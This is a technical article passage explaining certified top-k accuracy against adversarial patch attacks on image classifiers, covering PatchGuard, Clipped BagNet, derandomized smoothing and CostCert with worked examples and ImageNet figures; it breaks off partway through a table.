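# Certified top-k accuracy for image classifiers with many classes

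## What a certified top-k guarantee says

Certified top-k accuracy measures how well an image classifier withstands deliberate tampering with its input. It is the share of test images for which we can prove that no attack of a stated kind can push the correct label out of the classifier's k highest-ranked labels. Most work on these proofs concerns k = 1, where the correct label must stay in first place. A larger k gives a weaker guarantee, which is useful mainly when the classifier chooses among many labels and someone looks at more than its first answer.

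### Ranked labels and top-k accuracy

An image classifier takes an image $x$ and gives a score to every label, or class, in a fixed list of $N$. Sorting the labels by score yields a ranking $g(x) = \langle y_1, \dots, y_N \rangle$, and $g^k(x)$ stands for its first $k$ entries. Let $y_0$ be the true label, the one that human annotators gave the image. The classifier is top-k correct on $x$ if $y_0$ appears in $g^k(x)$. In the notation of Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, its top-k accuracy on a test set $\mathbb{D}$ is

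$$acc_{clean}(k) = \frac{|\{x \in \mathbb{D} : y_0 \in g^k(x)\}|}{|\mathbb{D}|}.$$

The subscript means clean accuracy, which is accuracy on images that nobody has attacked. With k = 1, it is the ordinary percentage of correct answers.

The practice of counting five answers comes from ImageNet, a collection that grew to over 14 million hand-annotated images in more than 20,000 categories. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of how researchers test vision systems, credits the annual ImageNet contest, which began in 2010 and used 1,000 of those categories, with making top-1 and top-5 accuracy popular. The organisers allowed five answers because their labels were incomplete, not for security reasons. With more than a million images, they could label only one kind of object in each. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gives the example of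 a picture labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple, where an algorithm can't tell which of the two to name. An algorithm could therefore submit up to five labels per image, and its answer counted as correct if any of them matched. The organisers also tried top-1 error and a graded error that penalised confusing two dog breeds less than confusing a dog with a container ship. All three measures ranked the competitors in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers kept only top-5.

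### The patch attack

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, photographed a tabletop with a banana and a notebook on it. VGG16, a standard ImageNet network, classified the photograph as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they laid a small printed sticker on the table, the same network classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. To make the sticker, they pasted a patch onto many training images at random positions, sizes and angles, and adjusted its pixels step by step to raise the average log-probability of "toaster". Because they averaged over many scenes, the sticker works in scenes that the attacker has never seen. The sticker is conspicuous, but this matters little where no person checks the inputs. Brown and colleagues suspect that the task itself causes the weakness, because networks trained with one label per image learn to pick out the most salient object,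 and an optimised patch is more salient than any real one.

A patch attack, in the sense that the proofs need, is any change of pixels inside one small region placed anywhere on the image. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, write the set of images that an attacker can produce from $x$ as

$$\mathcal{A}(x) = \{(1 - p) \odot x + p \odot x'' \;:\; p \in P\}.$$

Here $p$ is a grid the same size as the image, with ones inside the patch and zeros outside, and $P$ contains one such grid for every allowed position. The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $x''$ is any image. The first term keeps the original image outside the patch, and the second fills the patch with whatever the attacker chooses. The patch may cover the object the classifier is supposed to recognise, and the attacker may know the network and its defence in full. The defender knows only an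 upper limit on the patch's size. Most experiments use a single square covering 1% to 3% of an ImageNet image. A proof about $\mathcal{A}(x)$ gives no protection against two separate patches, a larger patch, or faint noise spread over the whole image, because these fall outside the set.

An attacker defeats a classifier that returns k labels by finding some $x' \in \mathcal{A}(x)$ with $y_0 \notin g^k(x')$. There are too many candidates to try them all. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, a square of 32 × 32 pixels (about 2% of the area) fits in 37,249 positions. The square has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, so at each position it can be filled in $256^{3072}$ ways, a number with about 7,400 digits.

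### Accuracy under known attacks and certified accuracy

Researchers can at least test a classifier on some members of the set. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) prepared ten patches of 50 × 50 pixels, each designed to cause a particular wrong label, and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet pictures with random shifts and rotations. They measured the top-1, top-5 and top-10 accuracy of 127 networks on the patched pictures. For ResNet18, one of the three networks used to optimise the patches, top-1 accuracy fell from 69.7% to 28.9% and top-5 accuracy from 88.3% to 53.5%. For GoogLeNet, which was not used to optimise them, top-5 accuracy fell from 89.5% to 70.2%.

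These figures are empirical and depend on the attack. Pintor and colleagues call their evaluation approximate, since computing a new attack against each network would measure its robustness more accurately. Xiang and colleagues optimised a separate patch for each picture, tried five random locations, and counted any wrong label as a success. Their patches covered only 3% of the pixels, against about 5% in *ImageNet-Patch*, and an undefended ResNet-50 gave the wrong first label on 99.9% of 5,000 images. The two results are not strictly comparable because the networks differ, but the smaller, tailored patches did far more damage, which suggests that tailoring can make a large difference.

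Certified accuracy does not depend on any attack algorithm. It counts only images for which a mathematical argument covers the whole of $\mathcal{A}(x)$, including attacks that nobody has yet invented. On a given set of test images, the accuracy that would survive the best possible attack therefore lies between two numbers:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under the worst attack} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under a known attack}.$$

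The interval between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be very wide. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, report both figures for k = 1 on 2,000 pictures of German road signs. A ResNet-50 inside a defence called PatchCleanser correctly classified 74.6% of the pictures when they carried real adversarial patches, but the proof succeeded for only 4.8%. Retraining the network on partly covered signs raised the figures to 85.7% and 60.0%. Part of the original 70-point gap may reflect a weak attack, since the team had optimised its patches against the network without its defence. The rest may come from the proof method, which can fail on an image that no patch would defeat. Neither number shows how much each cause contributes, but only the lower one is safe to rely on against an attacker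 who keeps trying.

### The definition and what follows from it

An image $x$ with true label $y_0$ is k-certified if a proof establishes that

$$\forall x' \in \mathcal{A}(x): \; y_0 \in g^k(x').$$

Zhou and colleagues add the condition that $y_0 \in g^k(x)$, which makes explicit that the classifier must also get the clean image right. In practice a certification procedure $c(x, k)$ examines the image and returns "true" only if its proof succeeds. Certified top-k accuracy is then

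$$acc_{cert}(k) = \frac{|\{x \in \mathbb{D} : c(x,k) = \text{true} \,\wedge\, y_0 \in g^k(x)\}|}{|\mathbb{D}|}.$$

Certified top-k accuracy is measured over the whole test set, so an image that the classifier gets wrong without any attack lowers it as much as an image for which the proof fails.

A certified top-k guarantee is a form of certified recovery, meaning that the correct label stays in the returned list even during an attack. Certified detection is a weaker guarantee that only requires the system to raise a warning. The top-k guarantee doesn't fix the order of the k labels or the identity of the other k − 1, so with k = 5 an attacker may still be able to put a label of their choice first and push the true one down to fifth.

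Certified top-k accuracy never decreases as k grows, because the first k labels are always among the first k + 1, so a proof for k also holds for k + 1. It cannot exceed clean top-k accuracy, because an attacker can fill the patch with the original pixels, which makes $x$ itself a member of $\mathcal{A}(x)$. At k = N it reaches 100% for any classifier, since the list then contains every label.

On ImageNet with 2% patches, Zhou and colleagues' CostCert has a certified accuracy of 41.0% for k = 1 and 66.4% for k = 5. Some of this 25-point gain comes from the task being easier even without an attack, since clean accuracy also rises, from 70.3% to 87.7%. But clean accuracy rises by only 17 points, so the gap between clean and certified accuracy shrinks from 29 points to 21. The true label is also harder to push out of the top k, because the attacker must raise five other labels above it when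 k = 5, compared with one when k = 1.

### Why the measure suits large label sets

A list of k labels drawn at random contains the true one with probability k/N, which is also a natural baseline for certified top-k accuracy. Suppose a program ignores the image and always returns the same five labels. No patch can change its output, so every image whose true label is on the list is 5-certified. These images make up 5/N of the test set if the classes are equally common. If some classes are more common than others, the program can do better by returning the most common ones.

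| Dataset | Classes (N) | Chance rate, top-1 | Chance rate, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100 | 1% | 5% |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 43 | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | 10% | 50% |

A program that ignores the image and always names the same five classes has a certified top-5 accuracy of 50% on CIFAR-10, so a reported 60% or 70% would mean very little. On ImageNet the same program certifies one image in 200. Chance rates also differ between the datasets on which researchers do report top-5 figures. CostCert certifies 66.4% of ImageNet images against patches covering 2% of the image, and 68.4% of CIFAR-100 images and 66.8% of GTSRB images against patches covering 2.4%. These percentages are almost the same, but the GTSRB result is much less informative than the ImageNet one, because five classes out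 of 43 include the right one by chance 23 times as often as five out of 1,000.

### Evidence from many small views

Most classifiers with a certificate against patches add up evidence from many small views of the image. An ordinary network has much larger views. Each local feature that ResNet-50 extracts depends on a region of 483 × 483 pixels, more than an entire 224 × 224 picture, so a patch in any position can influence most of the features at once. BagNet-17, a variant that Xiang and colleagues use, has views of only 17 × 17 pixels, spaced 8 pixels apart in a 26 × 26 grid. A patch 32 pixels wide overlaps at most (32 + 17 − 1)/8 = 6 views in each direction, or 36 of the 676. Other systems hide everything except a narrow band of columns, have a base classifier label what remains, repeat this for every position of the band, and count the labels as votes. In both designs, the patch doesn't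 change the evidence from views it doesn't touch, so the proof only has to establish whether the few remaining views could change the outcome. PatchGuard, for instance, does this by counting the wrong labels that could overtake the true one. Using small views lowers accuracy on clean images, because a small fragment often shows too little to identify an object. Without any defence or attack, the BagNet has a top-1 accuracy of 56.5% on ImageNet, against 76.1% for ResNet-50.

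### A figure computed in advance

Researchers compute certified accuracy before the classifier is deployed. The procedures of Xiang and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues and Saxena and colleagues all take a clean image and its true label. They need the label because the proof concerns its place in the ranking, and the clean image because the proof starts from evidence that an attacker has not yet altered. Once deployed, a classifier receives images that have no label and may already contain a patch. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *MRCert* that existing recovery defences mostly give their guarantees before deployment and for unaltered images.

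A certified top-5 accuracy of 66.4% describes a population of images. If new photographs resemble the test set, then for about two thirds of them no allowed patch could remove the true label from the top five. A user who receives five labels does not learn whether their photograph belongs to that group. Certificates for single unlabelled images exist, but they must cover something other than the rank of the true label, because that label is unknown.

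## PatchGuard: counting the rivals that could overtake the true label

Small views limit how many local scores a patch can affect, but not how large it can make them. Brendel and Bethge (2019) introduced BagNet in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* because they wanted a network whose decisions are easier to explain. BagNet computes one score per class for every view and ranks the classes by their average score over all the views. Averaging gives no protection by itself, because one enormous score can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. Attacks exploit this. When Xiang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, the patched images tended to contain much larger local scores than the clean ones.

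In 2020 two research groups proposed ways to stop a few huge scores from deciding the result. Clipped BagNet caps every score, while PatchGuard deletes the region where a class's scores are highest. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues still knew of no other methods that scaled to ImageNet and gave top-k guarantees against patches.

### Clipped BagNet

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Clipped BagNet*, pass each local score $u$ through a squashing function before adding the scores up:

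$$\text{clip}(u) = \tanh(0.05\,u - 1).$$

The clipped score always lies between −1 and 1. A score of 20 becomes 0, a score of 60 becomes 0.96, and a score of a million becomes just under 1, so raising an already high score gains the attacker almost nothing. In each view that the patch touches, the true class scores at least −1 and a rival at most 1, so a patch that touches $m$ views can give a rival a lead of at most $2m$ across those views. The proof adds up the clipped scores over the untouched views and succeeds if the true class leads its closest rival by more than $2m$.

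A patch 32 pixels wide touches 36 of BagNet-17's 676 views, so the true class needs a total lead of more than 72 across the other 640. That is an average of only 0.11 per view on a scale from −1 to 1, but few views are informative, and those need large scores to make up the total. Clipping reduces these large scores. On ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes, Xiang and colleagues found that limiting BagNet-17's scores to between 0 and 5 lowered its clean accuracy from 95.9% to 87.9%. The same limits lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy by only 0.6 points.

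Zhang and colleagues reported certified top-5 accuracies on ImageNet of about 20%, 10% and 5% for patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the pixels. The network's clean top-5 accuracy was 83.6%, so about three quarters of the correctly classified images had no guarantee even against the smallest patch. They did not report certified top-1 accuracy, but Xiang and colleagues ran the defence and measured it at 13.4%, 7.1% and 3.1%. Clean top-1 accuracy was 62.0% in the original work and 49.5% in the later measurement, so the two teams' set-ups evidently differed, and the gap between the certified top-1 and top-5 figures is not a reliable measure of the gain from a larger k.

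### Masking the strongest window

PatchGuard also starts from BagNet's local scores, which for BagNet-17 form a 26 × 26 grid for each of the 1,000 classes. It first replaces every negative score with zero, and the resulting scores are the evidence for each class. Negative scores contribute little to correct answers on clean images, but an attacker could use very negative ones to lower the true class's score. Removing them lowers clean accuracy on ImageNette by 0.4 points. PatchGuard sets no upper limit, so informative fragments keep their large scores.

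PatchGuard then needs to know how large a block of the grid a patch can touch. Let $p$ be the patch's width in pixels, $r$ the width of a view, and $s$ the distance between the starting points of neighbouring views. A view overlaps the patch if it starts on one of the patch's $p$ pixels or on one of the $r - 1$ pixels just before them. Views start every $s$ pixels, so along one side of the grid the patch touches at most

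$$w = \left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

views, where the brackets mean rounding up. BagNet-17 has $r = 17$ and $s = 8$. Squares covering 1%, 2% and 3% of a 224 × 224 image are 23, 32 and 39 pixels wide, which gives windows of 5 × 5, 6 × 6 and 7 × 7 views. These are 3.7%, 5.3% and 7.2% of the grid. The window covers a larger share of the grid than the patch does of the image, because a patch affects every view that it even partly overlaps.

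For each class separately, PatchGuard slides a window of this size over the grid, finds the position that holds the most evidence for that class, and deletes the evidence there. The class's final score is the sum of what is left:

$$s_y = \text{total evidence for } y \;-\; \text{evidence for } y \text{ in its strongest window}.$$

PatchGuard ranks the class with the highest final score first. It can delete different windows for different classes. A patch designed to produce "toaster" must concentrate its evidence in a small block, which PatchGuard is likely to delete when it scores "toaster".

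The defence can't detect whether an image contains a patch, so it deletes a window for every class on clean images too. This lowers accuracy only slightly, because the evidence for a class usually extends beyond one window. When Xiang and colleagues deleted a 6 × 6 window at each possible position in turn on ImageNette, average accuracy fell from 95.9% to 95.8%. They also tested deleting a window only if it held more than a set fraction of the class's evidence. A higher threshold leaves more clean images untouched, but an attacker can add evidence up to the threshold without triggering the mask. With no threshold, clean accuracy was 95.0% and certified accuracy against 2% patches was 86.7%. Switching the mask off entirely raised clean accuracy to 95.5% but reduced certified accuracy to zero.

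### An upper bound for each rival and a lower bound for the true class

The proof covers each window position separately, under the assumption that the attacker controls all the evidence inside the window. A 6 × 6 window fits in the 26 × 26 grid at 21 × 21 = 441 positions, so the proof covers 441 cases without examining individual patches.

Take a rival class, meaning any class other than the true one. Let $t$ be its evidence outside the attacker's window, which the attacker can't change, and $e$ the evidence that the attacker places inside. PatchGuard deletes the strongest window it can find, which holds some amount $e'$. The attacker's own window was among the candidates, so $e'$ is at least as large as $e$, and the rival's final score is

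$$t + e - e' \;\le\; t.$$

However much evidence the attacker adds for a rival class, the rival's final score can't exceed the evidence it already had outside the patch. The attacker can still raise that score by changing which window PatchGuard masks. On a clean image, PatchGuard masks the window with the most evidence for the rival. If the patch contains even more evidence, PatchGuard masks the patch instead, and the evidence in the original window still counts towards the rival's score.

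In the worst case, the attacker reduces the true class's evidence inside the patch to zero, for example by covering the object with something blank. PatchGuard then deletes the strongest window of what remains, as it does for every class. The lower bound for the true class is therefore its total evidence on the clean image minus both losses. Leaving some of the evidence inside the patch would not help the attacker, because each unit left there raises the total by one and the deleted amount by at most one.

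For k = 1, the proof succeeds if no rival's upper bound exceeds the true class's lower bound at any window position. These bounds are conservative because they assume the attacker can produce any local scores, even if no pattern of pixels would produce them.

### The counting rule for top-k

For larger k, Xiang and colleagues keep the same bounds and count how many rivals could overtake. At each window position they collect the rivals whose upper bound exceeds the lower bound of the true class:

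$$S(w) = \{\, y \ne y_0 \;:\; \text{upper bound of } y > \text{lower bound of } y_0 \,\}.$$

If $S(w)$ contains at most $k - 1$ classes at every position, the image is k-certified, because at most $k - 1$ classes can rank above the true label. Zhou and colleagues trace the theorem behind this count to *Clipped BagNet*. Their version also counts rivals whose upper bound equals the true label's lower bound, which is safer if the classifier's tie-breaking rule is unknown.

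Here is an example small enough to check by hand. Suppose that an image of a heron has a single row of six views, and that a patch can touch any two neighbouring ones. The classifier knows four birds, with this evidence in the six views:

| Class | Evidence in views 1 to 6 | Total | Strongest pair | Final score, clean image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron (true) | 4, 3, 5, 4, 3, 4 | 23 | 9 | 14 |
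| Stork | 1, 1, 4, 3, 1, 1 | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| Crane | 3, 2, 1, 2, 0, 1 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Egret | 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Without an attack the heron wins by 14 to 4. Now let the patch cover views 5 and 6. The heron's evidence there drops from 7 to 0, leaving 16, and the mask removes views 3 and 4, which hold another 9. Its lower bound is 7. The stork has 9 units of evidence outside the patch and the crane has 8, so either could overtake. The egret has only 2. Repeating this for every patch position gives:

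| Views under the patch | Heron, lower bound | Stork, upper bound | Crane, upper bound | Egret, upper bound | Rivals that could overtake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 7 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 and 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 and 6 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 2 |

The largest count is 2, so the image is 3-certified, but the proof fails for k = 1 and k = 2. The heron's large lead on the clean image was not enough to certify a smaller k, because the heron lost half of its final score and the stork more than doubled its own. The stork gained because the patch drew the mask away from views 3 and 4. One pass over the window positions determines which values of k can be certified, since the smallest is always the largest count plus one.

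### Results on ImageNet

Xiang and colleagues published these figures for PatchGuard with BagNet-17 on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. All values are percentages of the test images:

| k | Clean, 1% patch | Certified, 1% patch | Clean, 2% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Clean, 3% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.1 | 32.2 | 54.6 | 26.0 | 54.1 | 19.7 |
| 2 | 65.9 | 48.3 | 65.5 | 43.8 | 64.9 | 38.2 |
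| 3 | 71.3 | 52.2 | 70.8 | 48.7 | 70.2 | 44.1 |
| 4 | 74.6 | 53.9 | 74.2 | 51.3 | 73.7 | 47.4 |
| 5 | 77.0 | 54.8 | 76.6 | 52.9 | 76.2 | 49.6 |

Clean accuracy changes slightly with patch size because PatchGuard deletes a larger window to guard against a larger patch. Certified accuracy depends much more on patch size at k = 1 than at k = 5. Increasing the patch size from 1% to 3% lowers certified accuracy from 32.2% to 19.7% at k = 1, but only from 54.8% to 49.6% at k = 5. PatchGuard certifies more images at k = 2 against 3% patches (38.2%) than at k = 1 against 1% patches (32.2%), so allowing one rival ahead of the true label more than offsets a threefold increase in the patch's area.

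These were large improvements at k = 1. In the same team's tests against 2% patches, Clipped BagNet certified 7.1% of ImageNet images, and derandomized smoothing, which counts votes from narrow bands of the image, certified 14.0%. The mask does not account for all of PatchGuard's advantage. Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, object that Clipped BagNet and PatchGuard both add protection only after ordinary training, which leaves extra settings to tune. Their own defence reduces every local score to 0 or 1 and trains the network with that restriction.

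The final version of PatchGuard, which cites that work, also changes the training. For 20 extra passes through the training data, Xiang and colleagues delete the window with the most evidence for the true class, so the network learns to use evidence elsewhere in the picture. Against 2% patches, PatchGuard with ordinary training had a certified top-1 accuracy of 13.3%, almost twice that of Clipped BagNet. The new training raised it to 26.0%, with almost no change in clean accuracy.

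The number of classes also matters. On ImageNette, where each image has nine possible rivals, PatchGuard's certified top-1 accuracy was 89.0% against 1% patches and 83.0% against 3% patches. With 999 rivals, it was 32.2% and 19.7%. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the number of classes alone, because ImageNette's classes include things as different as a church, a parachute and a golf ball. But a proof for k = 1 fails if even one rival passes the test at one position, so having many similar classes gives it far more chances to fail.

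### Splitting the gain from top-1 to top-5

Against 1% patches, certified accuracy rises by 22.6 points between k = 1 and k = 5. As with CostCert, part of that increase comes from the easier clean measure, and the rest from the proof succeeding on a larger share of the images that the classifier gets right. The following calculation from the published table separates the two. Let $q(k)$ be certified accuracy divided by clean accuracy, which is the share of top-k correct images that are k-certified. Then

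$$acc_{cert}(5) - acc_{cert}(1) = \underbrace{[acc_{clean}(5) - acc_{clean}(1)]\; q(1)}_{\text{easier clean measure}} + \underbrace{acc_{clean}(5)\,[q(5) - q(1)]}_{\text{larger share certified}}.$$

For 1% patches, the certified share of clean accuracy, $q(k)$, rises from 32.2/55.1 = 0.584 for top-1 to 54.8/77.0 = 0.712 for top-5. Certified accuracy rises by 22.6 points, of which 21.9 × 0.584 = 12.8 come from higher clean accuracy and 77.0 × 0.127 = 9.8 from the larger certified share.

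| Patch size | $q(1)$ | $q(5)$ | Total gain | From the easier clean measure | From the larger certified share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 58.4% | 71.2% | 22.6 points | 12.8 | 9.8 |
| 2% | 47.6% | 69.1% | 26.9 points | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| 3% | 36.4% | 65.1% | 29.9 points | 8.0 | 21.9 |

More than half of the improvement with 1% patches reflects an easier task, while nearly three quarters of the improvement with 3% patches comes from the proof. The exact split depends on a convention, because the two changes multiply each other and the formula assigns their joint effect to the certified share. Assigning it to the clean measure would attribute 15.6 points to the easier task and 7.0 to the proof at 1%, and 14.4 and 15.5 points at 3%. Under either convention, the proof contributes more as the patch grows.

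A larger patch and the larger mask that goes with it both remove more evidence for the true class. This lowers the true class's lower bound, so more images have one or two rivals above it. These images all fail at k = 1, but many pass when the rule permits a few rivals. The certified share is also averaged over a group of images that changes with k. The images that become correct between k = 1 and k = 5 tend to be harder to certify than those that were correct from the start, because the classifier preferred another label for them even without an attack.

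### Why the second label brings most of the gain

Going from k = 1 to k = 2 adds 16.1 of the 22.6 points gained against 1% patches. The next three steps add 3.9, 1.7 and 0.9 points. The step to k = 2 also accounts for most of the gain against larger patches, with 17.8 of 26.9 points at 2% and 18.5 of 29.9 at 3%.

The counting rule gives these differences a direct meaning. An image becomes certified at k = 2 if, at its worst patch position, exactly one rival could overtake the true label. With 1% patches, the test images therefore divide as follows:

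| Rivals that could overtake at the worst position | Share of test images |
|---|---|
| None | 32.2% |
| One | 16.1% |
| Two | 3.9% |
| Three | 1.7% |
| Four | 0.9% |
| Five or more | 45.2% |

Images that fail at k = 1 mostly fall into two groups, those with a single dangerous rival and those with at least five. The first group probably exists because many ImageNet pictures have one close rival, such as a similar breed of dog or a second object in the same photograph. Evidence for that rival is spread over much of the image, so it survives outside the patch, while the other 998 classes have too little evidence to overtake the true label. This explanation is inferred from the totals, and confirming it would require counting which pairs of classes cause the failures.

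About half of the second group, 23.0 of the 45.2 points, are images whose true label is outside the top five even without an attack. In the other half, the classifier ranks the label in the top five, but the proof can't guarantee that it stays there under attack. The evidence for the true class is probably concentrated in a small part of these images, so the patch and the mask together can remove most of it. Once the true label's lower bound is close to zero, so many classes can pass it that a few extra places on the list don't help.

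The certified share shows the same pattern. Against 1% patches, it rises from 58% to 73% when k goes from 1 to 2, then falls slightly to 71% at k = 5. All of the gain against these patches after k = 2 therefore comes from clean top-k accuracy being easier to achieve at larger k. Against 3% patches, the share keeps rising after k = 2, from 59% to 65%, because larger patches leave more images with two, three or four dangerous rivals.

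### Choices the defender makes in advance

Wider views identify objects better, but a patch overlaps more of them. On ImageNette with 2% patches, clean accuracy was 96.3% with views 33 pixels wide, 95.0% with 17-pixel views and 91.8% with 9-pixel views. Certified accuracy was highest with 17-pixel views, at 86.7%, compared with 86.0% at 33 pixels and 82.8% at 9 pixels.

The defender must also choose the mask window before seeing any attack. If the real patch touches more views than the window covers, the guarantee no longer applies. Choosing too large a window is much less harmful. On ImageNette, PatchGuard certified 89.0% of images against 1% patches with the matching window, and 87.1% with the window meant for 3% patches. The defender must also know the patch's shape, since a long thin strip needs a different window from a square. Xiang and colleagues tested nine rectangles, each covering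 between 4% and 5% of an ImageNet image, and certified between 11.7% and 15.3% of images at k = 1 with the window fitted to each shape.

PatchGuard is fast, taking 16.6 milliseconds per image on ImageNette, compared with 12.1 for BagNet-17 alone. Xiang and colleagues also applied their mask to a network that classifies each vertical band of the image separately. This version took 404 milliseconds per image and certified fewer ImageNet images, 15.7% at k = 1 against patches covering 2% of the image.

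Later methods have surpassed all of these results. When Zhou and colleagues rebuilt PatchGuard on a vision transformer, a newer kind of network, its certified top-5 accuracy against 2% patches rose from 52.9% to 62.2%. The rebuilt system uses votes from bands of the image. The counting rule is weak in this setting because it tests each rival as if the attacker could give it every vote under the patch, although a vote given to one rival can't also go to another.

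## CostCert: an attacker's votes can be spent only once

Votes are easier to reason about than scores. If each small view of an image contributes exactly one vote, extreme pixel values in the patch count for no more than ordinary ones, and the attacker controls a fixed number of votes. CostCert, which Zhou and colleagues presented at a software reliability conference in 2025, is a proof method that limits the attacker to that number. It gives the same results as the older counting rule for k = 1, but for larger k it certifies many images that the older rule rejects, using the same votes.

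### Voting over narrow bands

Levine and Feizi proposed the voting scheme in 2020 in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*. It counts one vote for each ablated copy, a version of the image that shows only a narrow band of columns. They train the base classifier on such copies, and the final ranking sorts the labels by votes. An image 224 pixels wide has 224 copies, one for each column where the band can start. A band that runs off the right edge continues at the left, so all the bands are equally wide.

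The number of copies that a patch touches follows from the formula for PatchGuard's window, with bands in place of square views. Neighbouring bands start one pixel apart, so for a patch $m$ pixels wide and bands $b$ pixels wide the number is

$$\Delta = m + b - 1.$$

With bands 19 pixels wide, a patch 32 pixels wide touches 50 of the 224 copies and leaves the other 174 unchanged, so the attack budget is 50.

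Every band runs from the top of the image to the bottom, so the patch's height and vertical position make no difference. The 37,249 positions of a 32-pixel square therefore reduce to 193 cases. A guarantee against that square also covers a strip 32 pixels wide and as tall as the image, which has seven times the area. But a horizontal line one pixel high and 224 pixels long touches every copy, so no guarantee holds against it.

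The method is usually called derandomized smoothing. Earlier defences in this family classified a random sample of ablated copies, so their guarantees held only with high probability. The best of them for handwritten digits showed the classifier 45 of the 784 pixels at a time, and there are about $4 \times 10^{73}$ ways to choose those pixels, too many to classify them all. With only 224 bands, a computer can classify every copy and count the votes exactly. Levine and Feizi also tried showing small square blocks, but the base classifier was more accurate on bands, and more images could be certified with columns.

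Their proof for the first label requires the true label to lead every rival by more than $2\Delta$ votes, because each touched copy can take a vote from the true label and give it to a rival. This ignores which copies the votes come from. Xiang and colleagues give an example with eleven copies in a row, whose votes are right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, right. A patch touches three neighbouring copies, so the proof requires a lead of more than 6, and the true label leads by only 5 (8 to 3). But any three neighbours include only two right votes, so the true label still wins by at least 6 to 5. Later proofs therefore check each patch position separately, starting from its clean votes, which come from the copies that a patch there does not touch.

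The results depend heavily on how well the base classifier can classify an image from a narrow band of it. Salman, Jain and colleagues, in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, replaced the usual convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels layer by layer and has to process the hidden area too. A transformer cuts the image into small squares and relates every square to every other at each layer, and it can skip squares that are completely hidden.

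With 19-pixel bands and patches covering 2% of an ImageNet image, certified top-1 accuracy rose from 28.1% with a wide residual network to 38.3% with a transformer of similar size. Clean accuracy rose from 61.4% to 69.3%, and the time to classify 1,024 images fell from 694.5 seconds to 31.5 seconds. Zhou and colleagues use the same kind of transformer and the same band width in all their experiments.

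### What the older tests assume

For a fixed patch position, let $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_y$ be the numbers of votes that the true label and a rival label $y$ get from copies the patch doesn't touch, and let $\Delta$ be the number of copies it does touch. At worst, every touched copy votes against the true label, leaving it with only $\alpha_0$ votes. A rival that receives all the touched copies' votes ends up with $\alpha_y + \Delta$.

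The unmasked test counts the rivals for which $\alpha_y + \Delta \ge \alpha_0$. The image is k-certified if this count is below k at every patch position. This is the counting rule from Clipped BagNet, applied to votes.

For k = 1 the rule is reasonable, since the attacker needs to promote only one rival and can give it the full budget. For larger k the attacker must promote several rivals, but the test still credits each of them with the full budget. On ImageNet with 2% patches, it credits 999 rivals with 50 votes each, a total of 49,950 votes, although the image has only 224 copies.

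In PatchGuard's masked test, a rival's upper bound is its clean votes $\alpha_y$, with no extra budget, but the true label loses a second window to the mask. The true label's lower bound is $\alpha_0 - M$, where $M$ is the largest number of its clean votes that fall within any $\Delta$ neighbouring copies.

Zhou and colleagues blame an inflated attack budget for the weakness of both tests. That is exactly right for the unmasked test, but the masked test is weak mainly because of the second window. The masked test also has a milder form of double counting. A rival keeps all its clean votes only if the attacker draws the mask away from them, which requires votes under the patch, and the test allows this for every rival at once.

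### The smallest tie cost

CostCert compares the number of votes an attacker would need to push the true label out of the top k with the number the attacker has.

The attacker needs k rivals with at least $\alpha_0$ votes each, if every tie counts against the true label. A rival with fewer clean votes needs $\alpha_0 - \alpha_y$ more, and a rival that already has enough needs none. Clean votes don't depend on what the patch shows, so the cheapest rivals to promote are always the ones with the most clean votes. Sort the rivals' clean votes in descending order, $\alpha_{(1)} \ge \alpha_{(2)} \ge \dots$ The smallest tie cost at this patch position is then

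$$C_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \max(0,\; \alpha_0 - \alpha_{(i)}).$$

The image is k-certified if $C_k > \Delta$ at every position, because the touched copies cast at most $\Delta$ votes in total and an attacker would need more than that to succeed. Giving some of those votes to the true label would only raise the total that the rival labels have to match.

In the same notation, the unmasked test requires

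$$\alpha_0 - \alpha_{(k)} > \Delta.$$

The unmasked test compares the budget with the k-th gap alone, whereas CostCert compares it with the sum of all k gaps. This sum is at least as large as the k-th gap, so CostCert certifies every image that the unmasked test certifies. When k = 1, there is only one gap, so the two tests are identical.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the difference with 17 copies of a panda picture and a patch that can touch three of them. The patch covers three copies that voted "panda":

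| Label | All votes | Clean votes | Total with the full budget | Extra votes needed to tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda (true) | 9 | 6 | | |
| Dog | 4 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Cat | 4 | 4 | 7 | 2 |

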